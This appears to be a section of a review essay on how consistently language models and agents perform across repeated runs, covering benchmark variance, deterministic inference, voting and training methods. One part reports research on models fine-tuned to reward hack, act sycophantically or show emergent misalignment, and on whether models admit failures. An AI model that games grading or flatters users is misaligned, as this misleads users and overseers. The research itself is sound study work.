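Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a dashboard from Rabanser and colleagues' group, publishes results for individual models that can be used to check how much this matters. It also reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k. The success rates and consistency scores below come from three of its pages: *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

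The remaining columns follow from those figures. The success rates fit three runs per task rather than five; GPT-5.5's 79.5%, for example, is 62 successes in 78 runs. With three runs, a task with mixed results scores 1/9 and every other task scores 1, so the average score shows how many tasks had mixed results. The total number of successes then narrows down how many tasks succeeded in all three runs.

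| Model | Success rate (%) | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks that always succeeded | Tasks that always failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5 | 0.761 | 7 | 1–3 | 16–18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3 | 0.795 | 6 | 12–13 | 7–8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5 | 0.829 | 5 | 18–19 | 2–3 |

Outcome consistency rose by only 0.07 from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5. That is two fewer tasks with mixed outcomes out of 26, which could easily be chance. But the share of airline tasks that succeeded in all three runs, an estimate of pass^3, rose from between 4% and 12% to about 70%. When all three runs of a task had the same outcome, it was almost always failure for Claude 3 Haiku and success for GPT-5.5.

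The two models also allow a fair comparison of consistency, because one succeeded exactly as often as the other failed. Their average success rates therefore left the same room for disagreement between runs, and GPT-5.5's runs disagreed slightly less.

At least for this pair, the more capable model, GPT-5.5, also varied its approach to the task less from run to run than Claude 3 Haiku did. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by comparing how often each type of action occurs and by counting the changes needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's. On both measures, a score of 1 means identical runs. GPT-5.5 scored 0.883 for types of action and 0.815 for sequences, compared with 0.760 and 0.613 for Claude 3 Haiku.

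Results on GAIA are less favourable. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* ranks agents by overall consistency. Near the top, one agent has a success rate of 20.0% and an outcome consistency of 0.72, and another has a success rate of 71.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.70. Four more agents near the top have success rates between 22.0% and 74.7% and outcome consistency between 0.64 and 0.70.

Raw scores are hard to compare because how much runs can disagree depends on the average success rate. If p̄ is the average over all tasks, the outcome variance is at most p̄(1 − p̄), which it reaches when every task has the same success rate. Dividing the observed variance by this maximum gives 0 if the agent either always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 1 if its success rate is the same on every task.

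Even after this adjustment, more accurate agents were not clearly more consistent on GAIA. This ratio is 0.44 for the agent with a success rate of 20.0%, 0.37 for the one at 71.5% and 0.48 for the one at 74.7%. The lowest of the six ratios, 0.33, is for an agent with a success rate of 34.7%. On τ-bench, the ratio is 0.37 for Claude 3 Haiku, 0.21 for GPT-5.2 and 0.26 for GPT-5.5. These values are all somewhat low because variance estimates from a few runs tend to be too low.

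Multiple solution paths also explain the GAIA results better. The agent with a 71.5% success rate scored only 0.54 for the similarity of its action sequences, while the three agents with higher similarity scores, between 0.65 and 0.73, all had success rates below 35%. GAIA's tasks are more open-ended, and Rabanser and colleagues found that Gemini and many Claude models take many more actions on the harder ones. With more actions, two runs have more chances to diverge.

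A newer model can be much more dependable than its predecessor and still sometimes fail on many tasks. For example, Claude Opus 5's pass^20 is 19 points below its single-run success rate on the business tasks of Li, Ko and colleagues.

### How much whole benchmark scores vary

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) examined variation in benchmark scores rather than in individual tasks. It tested 12 models on six benchmarks covering arithmetic puzzles, science problems, programming, questions that draw on several documents, difficult expert questions and sonnet writing. The target was 30 runs per model and benchmark, with the same prompt each time.

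Their main measure, Run Noise, is meant to capture how much a model's results vary between runs on the same benchmark. It was lowest for Gemini 3 Flash, which also had the highest average score, and highest for Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek R1, which had the two lowest. Several of the models come from successive generations of the same product line:

| Older model → newer model | Average score | Run Noise |
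|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano → GPT-5.4 nano | 0.51 → 0.45 | 1.73 → 1.18 |
| GPT-5 mini → GPT-5.4 mini | 0.57 → 0.62 | 1.09 → 0.89 |
| DeepSeek R1 → DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.23 → 0.65 | 3.40 → 0.85 |

The newer model has less Run Noise in all three pairs. GPT-5.4 nano had less than GPT-5 nano despite scoring lower, so better accuracy can't explain that change. Within each generation, the larger "mini" model also had less Run Noise than the "nano" one. Potatmitis and colleagues report the same result for GPT-4.1 mini and nano, and conclude that greater size makes models within a family more stable but doesn't eliminate the variation.

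The size of these differences is hard to interpret, however, because the published values don't fit the paper's definition of Run Noise. By that definition, the researchers rescale the scores on each benchmark so that their variance across all models and runs is 1. The variance within models should then average no more than about 1, but the 12 published values average 1.59. The values also tend to be higher for models with lower average scores (rank correlation −0.90). If the calculation divided the variation by each model's average score, low-scoring models would look noisier for that reason alone.

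A steady benchmark score also doesn't guarantee that a model will answer each question the same way every time. Potatmitis and colleagues split the variance in scores on individual questions by source. In the comparison of models, differences between whole runs explained only 0.6% of the variance, but 26.7% remained after accounting for the benchmark, the model, the question, and how hard each question was for each model. Most of that remainder is presumably variation between runs on the same question, which largely cancels out in the total score.

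The variation that remains in the total score can still change which model comes out ahead, so testing each model only once could lead to the wrong conclusion about which is better. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that draw on several documents, OpenAI's o4-mini usually scored higher than Claude Haiku 4.5, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did at least as well in about 12% of comparisons between single runs.

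Some of the variation does not come from sampling. Potatmitis and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 nano at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7, using three methods that direct the model through a series of steps. Scores varied about as much at 0 as at 0.7, and sometimes more. The methods may add their own randomness, but Rabanser and colleagues also found imperfect consistency at temperature zero.

The researchers also varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with ten runs at each setting. Higher effort used more tokens but did not reliably raise scores or make them less variable. Hägele and colleagues found a small benefit from larger reasoning budgets on GPQA, but they measured variation on individual questions, where an improvement is easier to detect than in a total score.

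## Which methods reduce disagreement between runs, and which kinds of training increase it?

Methods that make runs agree differ in which errors they remove. Deterministic computation makes a model repeat the same output, whether or not it is right. Voting across runs removes scattered mistakes but keeps the ones that most runs share. Training a model to be more certain strengthens its usual answers and often lowers accuracy after some early gains. Narrow supervised fine-tuning can instead make a model contradict itself on simple questions. Even a model that always agrees with itself may behave differently from another model trained the same way.

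### Making one output repeat

At temperature 0 the decoder makes no random draws, but the output can still change between runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

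The order depends on how many requests a server processes together, which changes with how busy the server is. Other people's requests can therefore alter the last digits of a token's score. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the text changes with it.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The researchers then changed how the software adds long lists of numbers, so that the order of addition no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 responses came out the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change raised processing time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic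 Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

Queens is part of New York City, so the 80 texts differed there only in wording. Rounding probably matters more for reasoning models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small differences in early tokens can grow into different reasoning traces and affect accuracy. The number and type of processors also change the output.

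A repeatable output can still be wrong. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of sampled runs. With temperature 0 and deterministic computation, it gives the same answer every time, so its success rate on that question becomes either 0 or 100%, depending on whether choosing the most likely token at each step produces the correct answer. The output also repeats only when the prompt is exactly the same.

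The computer that an agent operates can also behave differently from run to run. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* tested deterministic decoding on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks. The paper separately tested instructions rewritten to state exactly what would count as success.

| Agent model | Change | Success in one run | Success in all three runs (pass^3) |
|---|---|---|---|
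| Qwen3-VL-8B | Deterministic decoding | 0.329 → 0.293 | 0.222 → 0.166 |
| OpenCUA | Deterministic decoding | 0.226 → 0.259 | 0.125 → 0.180 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Deterministic decoding | 0.253 → 0.290 | 0.152 → 0.205 |
| GPT-5 | Clearer instructions | 0.576 → 0.681 | 0.454 → 0.576 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Clearer instructions | 0.702 → 0.731 | 0.612 → 0.673 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Clearer instructions | 0.508 → 0.555 | 0.357 → 0.382 |

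Deterministic decoding helped two agents and hurt the third. Even with it, all three agents completed some tasks on one run and failed them on another, presumably because of small differences in the desktop environment. When the researchers deliberately changed cosmetic details of the desktop, Claude's pass^3 fell from 0.612 to 0.557.

Clearer instructions raised pass^3 for every model, so part of the original inconsistency came from runs that interpreted a vague task differently. But much of the gain was higher accuracy. The difference between the two success columns shrank for GPT-5 and Claude but grew for Kimi, from 0.151 to 0.173. The rewritten instructions also drew on the script that graded the task, which ordinary users don't have.

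The researchers then gave each agent a plan based on its own earlier successes and failures. Two rounds of this raised GPT-5's pass^3 from 0.576 to 0.651, but Claude's ended slightly lower than it began.

### Averaging and voting

A user can also run the model several times and combine the results. If the runs are independent, averaging E of them divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged:

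$$\text{error} = \text{bias} + \frac{\text{variance}}{E}$$

If bias and variance each contribute 0.2 to the error, averaging 32 runs reduces the total from 0.40 to 0.206. Error-incoherence falls from 50% to 3%, because nearly all the remaining error is bias.

Hägele and colleagues tested the effect of averaging o4-mini's answers to GPQA questions. They collected 320 answers to each question, each giving a probability for every option. They averaged these in groups of up to 32 and compared ten separate groups of each size. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias did not change.

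If each run gives a single answer instead of probabilities, the user can take a vote. The table shows the effect of voting over 11 independent runs for a question with two options.

| Success rate of one run | Success rate of the vote | Disagreement between two runs | Disagreement between two votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
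| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Voting makes decisions more repeatable in every row, but it lowers accuracy in the top two rows, where the model is usually wrong. It also needs many runs when the model's success rate is close to 0.5. At a success rate of 0.6, two votes of 11 runs each still reach different decisions more than a third of the time.

Voting works well for answering questions because a wrong run wastes only computing time. An agent changes its environment as it works, so once one run has issued a refund or deleted a file, the next can't start from the same point. Hägele and colleagues therefore consider ensembling impractical for such tasks. Developers can avoid the problem when they can copy the environment. A coding agent, for example, can write five fixes in five copies of a program and submit only one.

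Another option is to vote on each action before carrying it out. An agent that must take 20 correct actions in a row and gets each one right 95% of the time completes the task 36% of the time. If each step has one right and one wrong action, a vote among three proposals raises the success rate per step to 99.3% and the completion rate to 86%. This assumes that the proposals fail independently. If the agent has misread the task, all three are likely to contain the same mistake.

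### Rewards for confidence

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so in 2025 several research groups tried to train models to be more certain, using rewards that are computed from the model's own output and need no correct answers. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three of these rewards. Two are from Agarwal and co-workers, one for low token entropy and one for high average log-probability per token. The third, from Zhao and co-workers, is for high self-certainty, a measure of how far the next-token distribution is from uniform.

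The covariance rule explains why such rewards narrow the distribution. If an option's reward is its own log-probability, the covariance between log-probability and advantage equals the variance of the log-probability, which can't be negative. Entropy therefore falls until the remaining options are equally likely or only one is left.

Under the natural policy gradient, each update in this training raises every probability to the power 1 + η and rescales the results. This sharpens the distribution as power sampling does, making the more likely answer even more likely whether or not it is right.

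Zhang and colleagues trained three base models from the Qwen family, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, on 7,500 mathematics problems. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined, and some training runs collapsed. For Qwen2.5-3B, they counted how many of 496 responses to MATH500 problems had the right answer and the required format:

| Updates | Right answer, any format | Right answer in the required format |
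|---|---|---|
| 0 | 291 | 260 |
| 20 | 289 | 288 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

The early gain came entirely from formatting. The model had not become better at finding the answer, and by update 40 it was clearly worse at it. The paper's text gives 235 as the final number of right answers, but its detailed breakdown lists 235 as the number of wrong answers.

The researchers think the model had become overconfident. Words such as "but" and "wait" tend to appear where a model is uncertain, so a reward for certainty discourages them. In Qwen3-1.7B, their frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 updates. A model that writes fewer of them may be checking its work less, though the count alone doesn't prove it.

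Results also depend on the starting model. Qwen2.5-Math, which had extensive mathematical training, continued to improve, as expected of a model whose favoured answers are usually right. Instruction-tuned models, which started with lower entropy and were already better at following the required format, gained little or nothing. When Zhang and colleagues blended the weights of a base model and its tuned version, blends with up to 15% of the tuned model improved markedly, while a blend with 20% hardly improved.

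Zuo and co-workers proposed a related method, TTRL, which uses a majority vote in place of the correct answer. The model answers each question several times, and TTRL rewards every run that gives the most common answer. This can correct mistakes that are spread over several wrong answers. If the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and six wrong answers have 0.1 each, the vote usually selects the right one and training makes it more likely. But if a single wrong answer has the other 0.6, training usually reinforces the mistake.

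Kim and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much a majority reward could achieve. Before RLVR, majority voting raised their smaller model's accuracy on test questions by about 11 points, to 72.0%. A majority reward that worked perfectly and affected each question separately would bring a similar gain and leave the model consistently wrong on the remaining 28%.

### Training for consistency

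Consistency training uses rewards or imitation to teach a model to agree with itself more broadly, for example across samples, phrasings or answer formats, and it also doesn't require known correct answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested how it affects models that already misbehave.

They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to show one of four faults:

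- Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded.
- Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice.
- Spurious correlation means relying on an irrelevant clue, here the mention of ambiance in restaurant reviews.
- Sycophancy means agreeing with users who are wrong, here about simple arithmetic.

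This produced 108 faulty models. The researchers applied seven consistency methods to these models in 602 training runs. Five of the methods train the model on examples it generates itself, for instance by choosing the most probable of three responses or by revising a draft. The other two, BCT and ACT, use pairs of prompts, one plain and one with a misleading cue such as a user's wrong answer. BCT trains the model to respond to the misleading prompt as it did to the plain one, while ACT trains the model's internal activations on the misleading prompt to match those on the plain one.

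| Fault | Runs in which the fault became rarer, all methods | Average change with ACT (percentage points) | Average change with BCT (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens erratic behaviours and strengthens stable ones. The sycophantic models followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, whereas reward hacking took many forms. It is fairly clear why BCT and ACT caused harm. They train the model to match its own behaviour on the plain prompt, so if that behaviour is already sycophantic, training spreads it. Other researchers used the same methods to reduce sycophancy in ordinary models, whose responses to plain prompts were usually sound.

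The improvements may have little to do with consistency. As a control, the researchers trained each model on one of its own responses to each prompt, without comparing or selecting responses. Reward hacking still fell in 70% of these runs and emergent misalignment in 80%. Sycophancy hardly changed in the control runs (−0.7 points on average), but it rose by 4.2 points when the method chose the most probable response and by 7.8 when the model revised its drafts. Selection and revision therefore seem to cause much of the harm, while the benefits come largely from retraining a model on its own output.

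In the Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions. All these figures are rates of misbehaviour, so they do not show how much more often runs agreed after training.

### Rewarding success on every run

A developer who wants every run to succeed could train for pass^k directly. For a question with success rate p, the gradients of the two multi-run measures are

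$$\nabla\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p, \qquad \nabla\,\text{pass}^k = k\,p^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

A question that the model solves 10% of the time has a weight of 3.8 under pass@8 and almost none under pass^8. At a success rate of 90%, the weights are reversed. A model trained for pass^k would therefore learn mostly from questions it already solves most of the time and very little from hard ones.

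*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) trains for pass@k instead, rewarding the best response in a set, which preserves variety and helps with harder problems. But *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) warns that training for pass@k can lower the success rate of single attempts, because it puts extra weight on hard prompts, and an update that improves results on those can worsen results on easier ones.

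Agents can also become more reliable without any reward for consistency. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) trains software agents in environments that can branch partway through a task, so it can reward individual steps. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 23.9% of tasks in all eight runs and 57.7% in at least one, compared with 18.7% and 53.8% after ordinary GRPO. The inconsistency gap between these two rates shrank only from 35.1 points to 33.8, because the agent also solved more tasks at least once. This fits a caution in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) that a model's pass@k neither predicts nor limits what it can achieve after further training.

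### Narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on narrow sets of examples can make models much less consistent. Graham and colleagues gave their 175-question contradiction test, on which models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06 nats, to versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned in this way. One had learned to write insecure code, another to exploit the way tasks were graded, and others to give politically slanted answers about economics. These models scored 0.10 to 0.85 nats higher than the average for the unmodified models. The insecure-code model averaged 0.89 nats, equivalent to about 2.4 equally common positions per question.

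When asked who it was 20 times, GPT-4.1 described itself in compatible ways every time, while the model trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities. A model trained on harmless personal details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography often claimed to be Hitler, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" Graham and colleagues conclude that this model associates many questions with Hitler and has no stable persona, whereas other researchers had described it as adopting one.

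A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, grouped the answers into positions. When the researchers shuffled the responses and had it judge them again, its verdict on whether a model held one position or several was the same 92% of the time. A second, much smaller judge agreed with the first, also 92% of the time. Errors of this size are too small to explain the differences between models.

Damage to the models' general abilities may explain some of the contradictions. The two least consistent models also lost accuracy on GSM8K, falling from 94% to 78% for the insecure-code model and to 74% for the reward-hacking model. Such damage can't explain all of the contradictions, because most of the other fine-tuned models contradicted themselves more often than GPT-4.1 without losing accuracy.

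Graham and colleagues suspect that the original model's habits remain active and compete with the new ones. This would resemble the unpredictable stage that reinforcement learning passes through on hard tasks.

The researchers tried three remedies. Adding reasoning to the training examples lowered entropy by 0.16 to 0.33 nats, but the models remained less consistent than unmodified ones. Rewriting the economics examples in the tone of an assistant made no clear difference. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary examples returned both economics models to baseline, but the researchers tried this only on those two models and call the result inconclusive.

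These results show that further training can make a consistent model inconsistent, even on questions unrelated to the new examples. All of the models went through supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning may not have the same effect.

### Differences between retrained copies

A model can make the same decision on every run and still differ from another model trained the same way. Suppose a developer repeats a training recipe 100 times, and 63 of the models always admit when they have failed at a task while the other 37 never do. Each model has zero self-disagreement, but two models chosen at random differ about 47% of the time.

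Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, found large differences of this kind. They used GRPO to train a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had already learned to report its failures. The task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target, and they rewarded only correct solutions. Across 20 training runs, the share of puzzles solved ranged from 34% to 49%, while the share of failed attempts that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The standard deviation of the admission rate was 3.9 times that of the success rate.

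Rounding alone could produce such differences. In one experiment, the researchers kept the random seed, data order and overall batch the same, and changed only how the computer divided each batch into smaller pieces. This would have no effect in exact arithmetic, but the admission rate ranged from 19% to 85% across six settings. Repeating one setting gave an identical model every time. The researchers also restarted training from a single saved point halfway through and varied only the later sampling. In the most extreme of eight such tests, ten continuations ended with admission rates between 11% and 88%.

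The likely reason is that the reward didn't depend on whether the model admitted a failure, so nothing corrected small chance differences as they grew. A test with a neutral phrase supports this. The researchers taught the model to write "Thanks for the question" with no rule about when to use it, and after reinforcement learning, some copies never used it while others used it up to 90% of the time. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, 19 of 20 copies followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

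A penalty for departing from the starting model can reduce variation between runs. Feng and colleagues applied one only to wrong answers in the correct format. On Countdown, the standard deviation of the admission rate fell from 0.189 to 0.089. Slower learning explains part of this reduction, as the penalized models also solved fewer puzzles, and ordinary models at a similar level of success had a standard deviation of 0.139. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty lowered the standard deviation from 0.28 to 0.09 and slightly raised the success rate.

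These were small models on controlled tasks, and tests with Gemma and Phi models did not show the same large spread.

Copies with similar overall success rates can also differ in which problems they solve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared how much 18 models, each further trained from one of two small base models, improved on mathematics problems that the base model rarely solved. The average improvement across models was highly reproducible. Duan estimates that even a perfect predictor based on the base model and the problem would have a correlation of about 0.9 with this average.

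Individual models were much less alike. Only 28% of the variation in a single model's improvements was shared among models from the first base, and 36% among models from the second. Sampling noise accounted for 5% and 7%, and the rest was specific to each model. Both findings can be true because averaging cancels much of the variation that models don't share. With a shared fraction of 0.36, the average of eight models has a reliability of 8 × 0.36 / (1 + 7 × 0.36) = 0.82, and its square root is the estimated limit of 0.9.

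Duan's models came from different groups that used different data and algorithms, so some of the variation between them comes from the training recipe rather than from chance. Still, an existing model was the best predictor of what a new one would learn. Improvements in existing and new models had an average correlation of 0.52 for one base model and 0.34 for the other, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for a combination of all the signals available before training.
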